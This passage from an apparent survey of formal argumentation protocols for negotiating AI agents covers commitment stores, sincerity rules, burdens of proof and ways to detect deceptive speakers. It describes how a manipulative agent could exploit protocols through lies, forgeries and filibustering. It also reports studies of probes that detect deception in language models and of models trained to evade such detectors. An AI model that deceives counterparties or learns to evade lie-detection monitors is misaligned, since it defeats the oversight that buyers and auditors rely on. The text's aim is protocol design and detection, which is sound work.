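A manipulator could use all of these. Suppose the supplier's agent claims that the batch is durable, the buyer's agent asks why, and the supplier's agent answers that the batch passed two tests. The buyer's store now contains "the batch passed two tests" and "if the batch passed two tests, it is durable", which together imply the claim that the buyer's agent questioned. If the buyer's agent questions durability again, the supplier's agent can demand that it accept the claim or give up one of the two statements.

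The buyer's agent can reject a commitment, but DC allows only one move per turn. Each answer from the supplier's agent can add two commitments to the buyer's store, and each challenge from the buyer's agent removes only one. The buyer's agent will therefore accumulate commitments it did not choose, even if it makes a challenge every turn. Worse, if the supplier's agent asks why the failed test is unimportant, the question alone puts "the failed test is unimportant" in the buyer's store.

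Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, tested a slightly amended DC by having two programs, Simon and Chris, debate capital punishment. The programs picked at random from the moves their software generated, and a referee program blocked illegal ones. Neither program was trying to cheat, yet the researchers judged 19 of the 258 legal moves to be fallacious. In one exchange, Simon stated that capital punishment is acceptable, Chris stated that it is not, and Simon then demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction in Chris's store. The researchers classed the demand as a straw man because the contradiction arose only from Simon's own statement being added to Chris's store.

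In another exchange, a simple question forced Chris to withdraw its commitment. DC forbids a party to repeat a statement that is already in both stores, and by then both stores contained "acceptable" and "not acceptable". When Simon asked Chris whether capital punishment is acceptable, the referee therefore rejected both "yes" and "no". Chris's only legal answer was that it was not sure, which counted as a withdrawal.

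Yuan and colleagues then revised the system. Their version, DE, separates what a party has asserted from what it has merely failed to dispute, and it allows challenges only to assertions. New transcripts with 146 legal moves contained no challenges to statements the other side had not made. But the straw man problem remained, because silence still counted as consent and a party could still be asked to reconcile its own assertion with a statement it had left unanswered. They suggest allowing such demands only about statements the party has itself asserted.

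A hearer can also be pressured to agree when the stores are separate. In a system by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, each agent reasons from its own beliefs plus everything the other side has committed itself to. Prakken shows that a bare claim can then force agreement. Suppose the supplier's agent claims durability based on a report that the buyer's agent has good grounds to reject. The buyer's agent has no direct argument that the batch is not durable, and the claim counts as support for durability, so it has to concede before the report comes up. Prakken's simplest remedy is to let agents reason only from their own beliefs and commitments. For agents with opposed interests, it also seems wise to put in an agent's store only what that agent has explicitly claimed or conceded.

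### When the winner's case holds up

The supplier's agent can win under one of these protocols even if the arguments on the record don't support its claim. In pure persuasion, a win for the proponent means that both sides are committed to the claim. Their joint commitments therefore trivially imply it, but the opponent may have conceded by mistake.

Prakken's 2001 paper gives two standards for judging a protocol. A protocol is sound if the proponent wins only when its opening argument is provable from what the parties have said. It is fair if, once that argument becomes provable, the proponent can win as long as nobody adds new information. Some protocols meet these standards when the information is fixed but fail them when the parties can add to it during the dispute.

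For the framework with *in* and *out* moves, Prakken proves a close match between winning and logic. An argument counts as defended if none of its premises faces an unanswered challenge and the speaker has not retracted any part of it in reply to a challenge. The theorem covers finite dialogues without surrenders in which the parties have made every counterargument that the premises stated so far allow, apart from pointless extensions of the same argument. In such a dialogue, the proponent is winning if and only if the dialogue contains an argument for the opening claim that belongs to the grounded extension of all the arguments one can build from the defended ones.

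The condition about counterarguments is hard to meet. In the rig example, even if the protocol allows several replies, the buyer's agent may not notice that a badly calibrated rig discredits the passes too. The supplier's agent is then ahead, although its own stated premises are enough to defeat its case. The theorem therefore offers little protection to an agent that is worse than its opponent at spotting objections.

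In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski study a simpler game in which both players argue about a fixed, finite argumentation framework. Here *in* and *out* describe arguments, not moves. The proponent claims that some argument is *in*, and the opponent keeps asking why. The proponent must justify calling an argument *in* by saying that all its attackers are *out*, and justify calling one *out* by naming one of its attackers that is *in*. The opponent concedes only when its existing commitments force it to.

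With the three arguments from the pump case, where B (the failed test) attacks A (the two passes) and C (the faulty rig) attacks B, the game goes as follows:

1. The proponent claims that A is *in*.
2. The opponent asks why.
3. The proponent answers that B is *out*.
4. The opponent asks why.
5. The proponent answers that C is *in*.
6. Nothing attacks C, so the opponent has to concede that C is *in*, then that B is *out*, and finally that A is *in*.

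The proponent wins, which matches the earlier calculation that the grounded extension is {A, C}. If A and B attacked each other and there were no C, the proponent would have to defend "B is *out*" by repeating that A is *in*. The rules forbid this, because the proponent may not give as a reason a claim it has already made that the opponent has not yet accepted. The opponent would win, and the grounded extension is indeed empty.

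Caminada and Podlaszewski prove that every such game on a finite framework ends, and that the proponent can win at least one game about an argument exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. Even then, the proponent may have no strategy that wins however the opponent plays. The length of a game grows only in proportion to the number of arguments. Fan and Toni, in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, prove soundness for dialogues in which the agents build the arguments as they go, using three definitions of which arguments are acceptable, including the grounded extension.

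### Endless challenges

Caminada and Podlaszewski's game ends because the players have a limited stock of arguments. In an open dialogue, the buyer's agent can ask why the batch is durable, why the test reports are reliable, why anyone should trust the laboratory, and so on forever. Prakken notes that one can generally prove termination only if premises must come from a restricted source, either the agreed background or the participants' own beliefs. DC doesn't define when a dialogue ends, and Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that it prevents circular argument but lets the parties prolong a dialogue forever by adding new propositions.

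Working out a provisional winner doesn't solve this problem, because a party that is behind can always challenge another premise. Prakken calls this filibustering. Human debaters mostly refrain from it out of cooperation or good sense, but he warns that self-interested software will search every option the rules allow for a way to avoid losing. One remedy is to agree in advance on facts that nobody may challenge, such as the laboratory's accreditation. Another is to let a referee shift the burden of proof by requiring the challenger to argue against the challenged statement.

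### What a transcript can reveal

Against some manipulation the rules work well. They can catch contradictions, as in the earlier warranty example, although detection has limits even in formal systems. To allow for limited reasoning power, DC recognises only "immediate" consequences, roughly those one step away. Suppose the supplier's agent has committed itself to these statements:

- The pumps have rubber seals.
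- If the pumps have rubber seals, they need an overhaul every two years.
- If they need an overhaul every two years, they do not meet the requirement.
- The pumps meet the requirement.

Reaching the contradiction takes two steps, so the buyer's agent would first have to establish on the record that overhauls are needed. If the agents write free text, a program also has to work out which statements their sentences express, as discussed in the section on language models.

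The rules also expose evasion. If the supplier's agent never answers a challenge to its durability claim, the claim is *out*, and any observer can see that the agent is currently losing. The agent can't just repeat itself, because a second reply to the same move must differ from the first. DC likewise prevents a speaker from supporting a claim with a statement that is under challenge.

The question move adds some protection against withholding. If the buyer's agent asks whether the batch failed any test, the supplier's agent can say yes, say no, or decline to commit itself. If there was a failure, saying no is a lie, and declining leaves a visible refusal in the record. But the buyer's agent has to think of the question, and no rule in this section obliges the supplier's agent to disclose a failure without being asked.

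A series of questions can also make a lie harder to sustain. Prakken gives the example of a witness who says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and only then whether all students aren't away at that time. The early questions work because they do not reveal their purpose. Prakken's framework does not allow them, because every move must attack or surrender to an earlier one. The rule that keeps the supplier's agent on topic therefore also deprives the buyer's agent of a good way to catch it lying. Mackenzie's system and Walton and Krabbe's allow such questions, but their dialogues are less focused.

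Formal dialogue rules do not stop an agent that lies consistently. A challenge does not help if the supplier's agent can answer it with three passes, one of them forged. Prakken acknowledges that participants in his framework can lie.

Adding more rules of the same kind would not help. An honest supplier's agent whose three tests really were passes could make exactly the same moves as the liar, producing the same dialogue d. Because a protocol with a public semantics computes Pr(d) without reference to beliefs, it must allow the liar every move that it allows the honest agent. The commitment stores and the winner would also be the same. To tell the two agents apart, a rule would have to use something outside the dialogue, such as the agents' beliefs or the laboratory's own copy of the report.

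## Rules that require sincerity, and who can check them

Some protocols do refer to beliefs, and forbid an agent to assert anything it cannot support from what it believes. If the supplier's agent obeyed such a rule, it could not guarantee pumps it knew nothing about, and under the strictest version it could not present an altered report as genuine.

### What each attitude allows

In *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge define three attitudes, or levels of strictness, for asserting claims and three for accepting them. Each agent has a private, possibly inconsistent set of beliefs, ranked by how firmly it holds them. An argument for p is a consistent set of beliefs that implies p, with no unnecessary beliefs, and is only as strong as its weakest premise. It is acceptable if it belongs to the grounded extension, which is worked out as before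 except that an argument can also withstand any weaker attacker. Agents may also use the other side's public commitments as premises.

| Strictness | The agent may assert p if | The agent may accept p if |
|---|---|---|
| Low | *Confident:* it can construct an argument for p | *Credulous:* p has an argument behind it |
| Medium | *Careful:* it can construct an argument for p and no stronger one for ¬p | *Cautious:* p has an argument behind it and the agent can construct no stronger one for ¬p |
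| High | *Thoughtful:* it can construct an acceptable argument for p | *Sceptical:* p has an acceptable argument behind it |

Suppose the supplier's agent knows of all three test reports. It believes that two passes mean a durable batch and that a failure means the opposite. Whether it may claim durability depends on how it ranks the two sides:

| The case against durability is | Confident | Careful | Thoughtful |
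|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, perhaps because the rig looked faulty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equally strong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stronger | Yes | No | No |

The confident attitude restrains the agent very little. The agent can infer from the two passes and its two rules about what test results mean that the third test was not a failure, and it is therefore allowed to say this, even with the failed report in its files. A careful agent is not allowed to say it if it is surer of the report than of either rule.

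The same table works for the buyer's agent if the three column headings are replaced with credulous, cautious and sceptical. But only evidence that the buyer's agent holds now counts against durability. If it has none, even a sceptical agent accepts the claim once it sees the two passes. No attitude requires the supplier's agent to mention the failure. In the first row, a thoughtful agent may claim durability and, when challenged, cite only the passes.

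An agent can also be lax about what it asserts and strict about what it accepts. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, point out that a confident but sceptical agent may put forward an argument that it would reject. They consider this reasonable for an agent with little time, since it can examine a claim properly once somebody objects. But it also lets a seller use arguments that it would reject if the buyer made them.

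### What follows if the agents comply

Assuming that agents have these attitudes, Parsons and colleagues can prove that a confident or thoughtful agent can always answer a challenge, because it asserts only statements for which it has an argument. But the answer may not be very useful. If the buyer's agent challenges a basic premise, such as "the first test was a pass", the supplier's agent can satisfy the protocol by offering the same premise as support for itself.

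They also prove that information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion dialogues under their protocols always end. The proofs rely on finite sets of beliefs and a rule against repeating a move, which prevent these agents from asking "why" forever.

Guaranteeing that an agreement rests on the agents' joint beliefs is harder. In the inquiry protocol, the agents look together for an answer that neither has, and they succeed only if their combined commitments contain an argument for it that both can accept. Those commitments come from the agents' beliefs, so a successful inquiry always has support in their joint beliefs. In the persuasion protocol, only the listener has to accept the argument, so a supplier's confident agent can persuade a buyer's credulous agent that a product is durable even if both hold stronger evidence against it.

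Neither protocol guarantees that a conclusion holds up against the two agents' combined knowledge. Suppose the supplier's agent knows that both passes came from rig 12, and the buyer's agent knows that any result from rig 12 is unreliable. They have a good objection to the durability claim only if they combine these facts. Otherwise, a thoughtful supplier's agent may sincerely make the claim and a sceptical buyer's agent may sincerely accept it.

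The inquiry protocol can also miss an answer that the agents' combined beliefs support. Suppose the supplier's agent believes that ceramic seals would make the batch durable, and that a successful endurance run would show that it is durable. The buyer's agent knows that the endurance run succeeded. If the supplier's agent opens with the rule about seals, the buyer's agent has nothing to add and the inquiry fails. Parsons and colleagues suggest letting agents put forward all the relevant rules at once or backtrack.

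### Why the rule binds only the willing

All these results assume that the agents have the attitudes. The objection to relying on that assumption has four steps:

1. Whether an agent may assert p depends on the arguments it can construct from its private beliefs.
2. The other agent and any referee see only the messages and the commitment stores.
3. Agents with different beliefs can send exactly the same messages, so the record does not settle whether an assertion was sincere.
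4. A referee cannot block or punish a breach that it cannot identify. The rule therefore restrains only agents that would have followed it anyway.

A sincerity rule therefore lacks a public semantics: nobody can check compliance from the transcript alone.

The objection is strong when the agents belong to rival companies, but step 2 does not always hold. A company that runs both agents can inspect them and use the attitudes as a design specification. Parsons and colleagues place the attitude in the agent's own decision-making, not in the protocol. The supplier could build a thoughtful agent in good faith, but the buyer would have to take the supplier's word for it.

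Checking would still be hard with access to the agent's beliefs. Deciding whether a set of beliefs contains any argument for a given conclusion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete problems, which are already intractable in the worst case. The thoughtful attitude also requires a search for counterarguments, and Parsons and colleagues show that finding out whether an argument has an attacker is just as hard. An honest agent with many beliefs may therefore be unable to tell whether it is complying.

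### Catching a speaker in its own arguments

Step 3 can be disputed, because a dishonest agent may still give itself away even if the record cannot prove insincerity in general. In *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, Sakama (2012) lets players put forward arguments they do not believe and asks how an opponent could detect them.

*Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama 2013) presents a later version of the game and gives the example of a prosecutor who relies on an eyewitness. The defence objects that the night was dark. The prosecutor replies that the witness saw the suspect under the light of the victim's apartment, although the prosecutor knows that the light was broken. The prosecutor would have lost without this reply.

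Sakama proves that an honest player wins if it has all the other player's information and more, so such a player has no reason to cheat. A player is tempted to cheat when it has run out of honest replies. Sakama also shows that dishonest claims of this kind arise only when players reason from assumptions that further information can overturn, such as "the light works unless somebody says otherwise".

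The detection rule checks whether a speaker's own arguments defeat one another. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) counts an argument as deceptive if a chain with an odd number of attacks links it to another argument that the same speaker has presented as acceptable, and if the speaker supplied every argument in the chain. (With two attacks, the first argument would defend the last, and a speaker can consistently hold both.) If the supplier's agent relies on two passes from rig 12 and later dismisses the failure because rig 12 was out of calibration, its second argument attacks its first, and the rule flags it.

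The detector needs no access to private beliefs, but it must recognise every attack between the arguments it receives. Arisaka and colleagues show that the rule can err in both directions, using the party game Mafia, in which players try to work out which of them is the killer. The rule flags an innocent player as deceptive for honestly switching their accusation from one person to another after hearing new evidence. It misses a killer who accuses the detective and never contradicts that accusation, even though the detective knows it is a lie.

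A liar can also exploit the allowance we would want to make for honest changes of mind. If its old and new arguments conflict, it can say that each attacks the other, and that it used to find the old one more plausible but now prefers the new one. For example, the supplier's agent could claim that it had only just heard about the calibration.

### Using a model of what the speaker knows

Takahashi and Yokohama's *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues* gives each agent its own argumentation framework and a prediction of the other's, which the listener can use to check for dishonesty. An argument is dishonest if the speaker's own framework does not accept it, and suspicious if the listener's prediction of that framework does not accept it. If the prediction is wrong, the listener can suspect an honest argument or miss a dishonest one.

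The protocol adds two moves, "suspect" and "excuse". The listener uses "suspect" to accuse the speaker of using one argument while hiding another that defeats it. The speaker must respond at once with an "excuse", a counterargument to the one it supposedly hid. If the speaker has none, the dialogue ends and the speaker counts as dishonest, whether or not it was.

In the pump case, the buyer's agent might say, "You know about the failed test," and the supplier's agent could reply that the rig was faulty. If the supplier's agent believes this, it has cleared itself honestly. If it doesn't, the excuse still works unless the buyer's agent can also suspect that the excuse is insincere, perhaps because it holds a calibration certificate that it thinks the supplier has seen.

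Takahashi and Yokohama prove that an honest speaker always has an honest excuse. The proof assumes that the listener never credits the speaker with an argument it does not have. Without that assumption, the buyer's agent could accuse an honest supplier's agent of hiding a report it had never received, and the supplier's agent might have no answer. They also prove that a speaker can clear itself if it has a counterargument for every line of attack the listener could take. A dishonest agent with enough arguments can therefore clear itself too.

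A further assumption, that the listener already knows about whatever the speaker might be hiding, matters more for the buyer. The listener builds its prediction from its own knowledge, so a buyer's agent that has never heard of the third test cannot suspect the speaker of hiding it.

In *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* (2018), Kokusho and Takahashi simulated every possible dialogue from 50 starting positions of each of four types. The types differed in which agent knew more and which could predict the other's arguments. Each position had fewer than 20 arguments. They counted a persuader as dominant in a position if it won at least as many dialogues as it lost. Against an opponent that was free to deceive, an honest persuader was dominant in 32%, 40%, 60% and 40% of positions across the four types. A persuader that was also free to deceive was dominant in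 36%, 40%, 62% and 40%.

Being free to deceive thus helped only slightly, but the accusation rule did not make deception a disadvantage either. The rule never turned a dominant persuader into one that mostly lost, whatever the position. Kokusho and Takahashi found no clear link between what the agents knew at the start and who won.

They also noticed that accusing can be a better move than arguing, because the other side loses if it cannot answer immediately. A manipulator could therefore use "suspect" to pressure an honest but slower agent.

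### Profiles and trust scores

Kontarinis and Toni, in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, do without a prediction of each speaker's arguments. They start from the premise that participants cannot see one another's private frameworks, and look for warning signs in how each one behaves. They compute three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Activity* is the share of a participant's turns in which it contributes something instead of passing.
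- *Opinionatedness* measures how consistently its contributions push the verdict in one direction.
- *Classifiability* measures how closely its contributions match one of several known bodies of opinion.

They predicted that participants with above-average activity and opinionatedness but below-average classifiability would lie more than average, because liars add convenient claims that fit no familiar view. They expected participants with low activity and high opinionatedness to be hiding information. They then simulated 100,000 debates with 12 participants each, some of whom they programmed to lie, hide information or do both.

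The lying profile flagged 237,237 of the 1.2 million participants. About 69% of those flagged lied more than average, compared with a third of all participants, but the profile caught only 41% of the above-average liars. The hiding profile caught more of its targets (54%), but only 52% of its flags were correct. These rates might justify looking more closely at a participant, but they would not justify rejecting a claim.

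The method also transfers badly to a sale. It compares each participant with a group average, but a sale may involve only two agents. It assumes that every participant belongs to a known body of opinion. An honest seller with good pumps will be active and one-sided too.

Arisaka and colleagues return to modelling the individual speaker, and give special weight to facts that the detector knows the speaker knows. The detector works out which of the speaker's new arguments stand up in the public debate, and which stand up in its model of the speaker's private position. If the two sets have no arguments in common, the verdict is "dishonest". If the sets are identical and the detector knows the arguments to be factual, the verdict is "honest". Otherwise, there is no verdict.

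If the buyer's agent has a copy of the failed report and knows that the supplier has one too, it can catch the supplier's agent lying about three passes. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether the supplier's agent is lying. It also can't tell if the supplier's agent is insincere but says only something vague that contradicts no known fact, which Arisaka and colleagues expect from speakers who want to protect their reputation.

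Verdicts feed into a trust score. A finding of dishonesty can never raise the score and a finding of honesty can never lower it, but the model leaves open how much it should change. When two speakers' arguments attack each other and the facts don't decide between them, the listener sides with the speaker it trusts more. This gives agents that meet repeatedly a reason to avoid detectable lies. Arisaka and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how quickly the scores would come to reflect real honesty. (A later section covers trust between bargaining models.)

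The methods that can firmly identify a consistent liar all need an independent source of information about what the speaker knows. In the pump example, a laboratory could tell the buyer how many tests it ran and who received the reports. The buyer's agent could then ask specifically for the third report, and would hardly need to reason about what the supplier believes.

### Reading a language model's internal states

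If the supplier's agent is a language model, its private state is partly accessible. A model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, as it produces text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the model is being deceptive. A reliable probe would undermine step 2 of the objection, because a referee could use more than the messages.

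Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then applied them to more realistic cases, including one where Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading. A probe with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this performance too weak for a robust defence.

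A calculation supports their caution. If one message in a thousand is a lie and the probe performs as well in a marketplace as in the tests, it would flag about ten honest messages in every thousand, and probably the one lie. More than nine in ten flags would then be false alarms. A flag could therefore justify requesting documents, but not canceling a contract.

How well lie detection works also depends on the kind of lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collected 72,863 honest and lying responses from four open-weight models and tested several detection techniques on them, some using the models' internal states and some using only text. The techniques systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone did not reveal whether the model had lied. Checking compliance with a sincerity rule requires detecting such lies, because a forged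 report reads like a genuine one.

A supplier could also train its agent to get past the probe. Cundy and Gleave studied a related risk by using a lie detector to help score a model's answers during training (*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, 2025). In some runs, the model learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. It learned to be honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when the training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour. The buyer would not know which kind of training the supplier had used.

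The buyer's agent could not run the probe itself, because it receives only text and the activations exist on the computers that run the supplier's model. Both companies would have to accept a third party with access to the model, and that party would have to confirm that the model it examined was the one that sent the messages. Even a perfect probe would measure only the agent's sincerity, so it would miss a forgery that the agent had passed on in good faith.

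## Burdens and standards of proof

A buyer's agent that can't tell whether the supplier's agent is sincere can still refuse to accept unsupported claims. Burdens of proof make this a rule by determining which party has to support a statement and which party loses if the support is too weak. A referee can apply them by looking at the evidence on the record, without knowing what either party believes.

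### Three burdens

Lawyers use the phrase "burden of proof" in several senses. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate three:

- The *burden of production* requires a party to offer some evidence on an issue. The threshold is low, roughly enough for reasonable people to disagree. A party that doesn't reach it loses the issue immediately. Once a party has reached it, this burden plays no further part.
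- The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the evidence, once complete, falls short of the required standard. It stays with the same party until the end.
- The *tactical burden* lies with whichever party would probably lose if nobody said anything more. No rule assigns it, and it can change hands any number of times.

Suppose the supplier's agent bears the burden of persuasion on durability. When it presents the two passes, the tactical burden moves to the buyer's agent, which would lose if it stayed silent. Evidence of the failed test would move the burden back to the supplier's agent, evidence of the faulty rig would return it to the buyer's agent, and a calibration certificate would move it to the supplier's agent again. But if the failed test never comes up, the supplier's agent has no tactical reason to explain it.

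The burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, the prosecution has to produce evidence of a killing and of intent, and persuade the court of both. The defence has to produce some evidence of self-defence, such as a witness who says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. The prosecution must then persuade the court that it was not self-defence. In a civil case, a defendant who says she was insane when she accepted a contract has to both produce evidence of this and persuade the court. If the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced, she loses, whereas an accused person is acquitted if the evidence of self-defence is evenly balanced.

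A designer of dialogue rules faces the same choice. Suppose the buyer's agent objects that the two passes came from a faulty rig. Under the criminal pattern, that agent needs only some evidence of a fault, and the supplier's agent must then show that the rig was sound. Under the civil pattern, the buyer's agent must prove the fault. A buyer that can't inspect the rig is much better off under the criminal pattern.

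Prakken and Sartor express these ideas in terms of defeat between arguments. A party meets its burden of persuasion if, at the end, it has an argument for its claim that survives all counterarguments. The standard of proof determines how much stronger an argument must be than an opposing one to defeat it without being defeated in return. A slight advantage is enough on the balance of probabilities, but proof beyond reasonable doubt requires a large one, without which the two arguments defeat each other and neither party has proved its claim.

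The usual argument game puts the whole burden of persuasion on the proponent, since the opponent only has to raise doubt. It therefore can't represent the insanity defence. Prakken solved this by assigning the roles of proponent and opponent separately for each statement, so that the defendant becomes the proponent of the claim that she was insane.

### Arguing about who must prove what

Two agents may also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the supplier's agent argues that the batch is durable because it passed two tests. The buyer's agent demands proof that the tests ran at full load, and the supplier's agent demands proof that they did not. *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (Prakken, Reed and Walton, 2005) shows how to extend a persuasion protocol to cover such disputes.

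They also find that these disputes are often really about the exact form of a rule. If the rule is "a batch that passes two full-load tests is durable", the supplier's agent has to show that the load was full. If it is "a batch that passes two tests is durable, unless they ran at reduced load", the buyer's agent has to show that the load was reduced.

Agents with opposed interests may never agree on the wording, and in ordinary persuasion dialogues nobody can force a party to admit it is wrong. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) therefore adds a neutral adjudicator. While the parties present their arguments, the adjudicator can use a special move to rule on who must produce evidence for a disputed statement. Afterwards, the adjudicator decides whether each argument is strong enough on its own and whether it survives the counterarguments.

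Prakken's example is a plaintiff who claims 500 euros under a sales contract:

1. The defendant disputes the signature on the contract. The judge rules that the plaintiff, who relies on the signature, must prove that it is genuine.
2. The defendant then claims to have been insane at the time, and presents what looks like a court document saying so. The plaintiff disputes the document. This time the judge rules that the plaintiff must prove it is not genuine, because it looks official.
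3. The plaintiff has a laboratory report showing that the document is a forgery, but submits it too late, and the judge excludes it.
4. The plaintiff argues that he could not have known about the insanity, because the defendant looked normal. The judge answers that he could have checked the court's register, and rejects the claim.

The two rulings on burden rest on legal rules, and Prakken argues that logical form alone could not have settled them. The example also shows that a procedural rule can harm a party's case, since the plaintiff might have won if the laboratory report had arrived on time.

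The company that runs a market for agents could act as adjudicator. But if it earns a commission on each sale, it has a financial reason to favor the seller over a buyer with doubts.

### Proof standards in Carneades

The rules must also specify how much proof is enough. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes a model, also implemented as a program, that can apply a different standard of proof to each statement. The model counts an argument only if the argument's premises hold, and it distinguishes three kinds of premise. The pump examples show one way to classify premises.

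| Kind of premise | Who has to support it | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The party making the argument, in every case | The batch passed two tests |
| Assumption | The party making the argument, but only after a challenge | The laboratory is accredited |
| Exception | The other party, which must show that the exception applies | The test rig was faulty |

An argument is *applicable* if its premises hold. In a later version of the model by Gordon and Walton, every argument also has a weight between 0 and 1. Let w₊ be the weight of the heaviest applicable argument for a statement, and w₋ the weight of the heaviest applicable argument against it, or 0 if there is none. Somebody has to choose the thresholds α, β and γ.

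| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | There is at least one applicable argument for the statement |
| Preponderance of the evidence | w₊ > w₋ |
| Clear and convincing evidence | w₊ > α and w₊ − w₋ > β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | w₊ > α, w₊ − w₋ > β and w₋ < γ |
| Dialectical validity | There is at least one applicable argument for the statement and none against it |

Suppose the argument from the two passes weighs 0.6 and the argument from the failure weighs 0.5. The durability claim meets the preponderance standard because 0.6 > 0.5. If the buyer instead requires clear and convincing evidence, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the claim fails. The supporting argument's weight exceeds α, but its margin over the opposing argument is only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is less than β. A buyer might accept preponderance for garden pumps and require the stricter standard for hospital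 pumps.

The supplier's agent could still win by finding an argument that weighs more than 0.8, or by removing the argument against its claim. If it shows that the rig in the third test was faulty, the argument from the failure is no longer applicable. Then w₋ falls to 0, the margin rises to 0.6, and the claim passes.

Ten more arguments of weight 0.6 would not help, because only the heaviest one counts. This offers some protection against a party that tries to win by making many arguments. But it also means that independent pieces of evidence don't add up unless somebody combines them into one heavier argument, even though, as Prakken and Sartor point out, a case intuitively seems stronger with each additional witness.

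### What burdens can prevent

Burdens of proof work best against bullshit. If the supplier's agent guarantees pumps it knows nothing about, it has no evidence to offer when the buyer's agent challenges the guarantee. Its claim then fails even the scintilla standard, and the buyer's agent wins the point without producing any evidence.

The supplier's agent might prefer to answer "prove me wrong". *Burdens of persuasion and proof in everyday argumentation* (2010) reports that the scholar Richard Gaskins considers this an increasingly common style of public argument and sums it up as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Prakken's framework for persuasion does not allow this reply, because a party can answer "why φ" only by arguing for φ or retracting it. In the adjudication example, the plaintiff tries something similar when he answers the dispute about the signature with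 "Why?", but the judge then assigns him the burden of proof.

Lies are harder to stop, because a forged report can meet the burden of production as easily as a genuine one. A rule like the judge's ruling on the signature would help. If the buyer's agent disputed a report, the supplier's agent would have to prove it genuine, perhaps by getting the laboratory to confirm it.

Withholding can survive too, since two genuine passes are enough to meet the burden of production. A designer can deal with this by changing what the supplier's agent has to prove. If it must establish that it has presented every test on the batch, it has to disclose the failure, lie about the number of tests, or lose. A lie of this kind is at least a definite statement that the laboratory's records could contradict. (A later section covers what a listener should infer from silence.)

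### How parties can abuse burdens

A buyer's agent that wants a lower price could wear the supplier down with the endless challenges described earlier. How much effort this takes depends on what a challenge must contain. Gordon and colleagues discuss two theories about critical questions, which are standard challenges to a particular type of argument. An appeal to expert opinion, for example, invites questions about whether the expert is reliable and whether other experts agree. On one theory, asking such a question is enough to make the argument fail until its proponent answers. On the other, the questioner must first supply some evidence of a problem.

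If asking is enough, obstruction costs almost nothing. But if every question needs evidence, an honest buyer's agent can get nowhere when the supplier holds all the records. Carneades lets the designer decide case by case, by treating some challenges as assumptions and others as exceptions. It seems reasonable to make the supplier's agent prove accreditation on request, since one certificate will do, and to make the buyer's agent produce evidence if it alleges that somebody bribed the technician. (Another later section discusses which side should win when a check runs out of time.)

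A seller can also try to place the burden of proof on a party that lacks the evidence. If the terms of sale say that a batch counts as durable unless the buyer proves that it failed a test, the supplier can win by keeping its test reports private. Gordon and colleagues note that civil procedure may give the burden to the party with better access to the evidence. For the pumps, the supplier's agent would then bear the burden on the tests, and the buyer's agent on the planned operating conditions.

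Some courts treat silence as consent, as Mackenzie's system DC does. Prakken and Sartor call this a *burden of contesting*, and report that in Dutch and Italian civil cases, judges must accept an uncontested factual claim even without evidence. The supplier's agent could exploit such a rule by making hundreds of unsupported claims and benefiting from each one the buyer's agent overlooks. Gordon and colleagues describe the Dutch rule differently. In their account, a plaintiff who alleges a contract must first provide evidence of offer and acceptance, and the defendant's silence settles the matter only after that. Their version is safer for agents because it requires the claimant to provide some evidence.

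A party could also abuse the numerical weights in Carneades. In the worked case, the supplier's argument weighed 0.6 and the opposing argument 0.5, and the margin of 0.1 was too small to meet the stricter standard. If the supplier could set the weights, it might give its own argument 0.85. That would raise the margin to 0.35 and pass the claim, although nothing about the pumps had changed. The model can't detect this because the weights are inputs. Prakken and Sartor likewise say that the logic in their own approach does not supply the standards for comparing arguments. The parties would need to agree on the weights before they see the evidence, or have a neutral third party set them.

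### Choosing rules that minimise mistakes

Most of the rules so far come from courts. A designer can instead ask which rules would lead to the fewest wrong decisions. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) answer this for a very small debate in *Debates and Decisions*. The same setup fits the pump example if the batch goes through five tests instead of three.

The batch is good enough if it passes at least three of the five tests. The results are independent and each is equally likely to be a pass or a failure, so all 2⁵ = 32 combinations are equally likely. Both agents know all five results, but the listener, who has to decide, knows none. The supplier's agent always wants the listener to accept the batch, and the buyer's agent always wants a rejection. Neither can forge a result, and each can present only results that favour its own side. The listener has time for only two results in total. A rule's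 errors are the combinations in which it leads to the wrong decision.

If only the supplier's agent speaks and the listener accepts any two passes, there are 10 mistakes, one for each combination with exactly two passes. Glazer and Rubinstein work out the lowest possible number for three formats:

| Format | Fewest mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One agent presents two results | 4 |
| Both agents present one result at the same time | 5 |
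| One agent presents a result, then the other replies with one | 3 |

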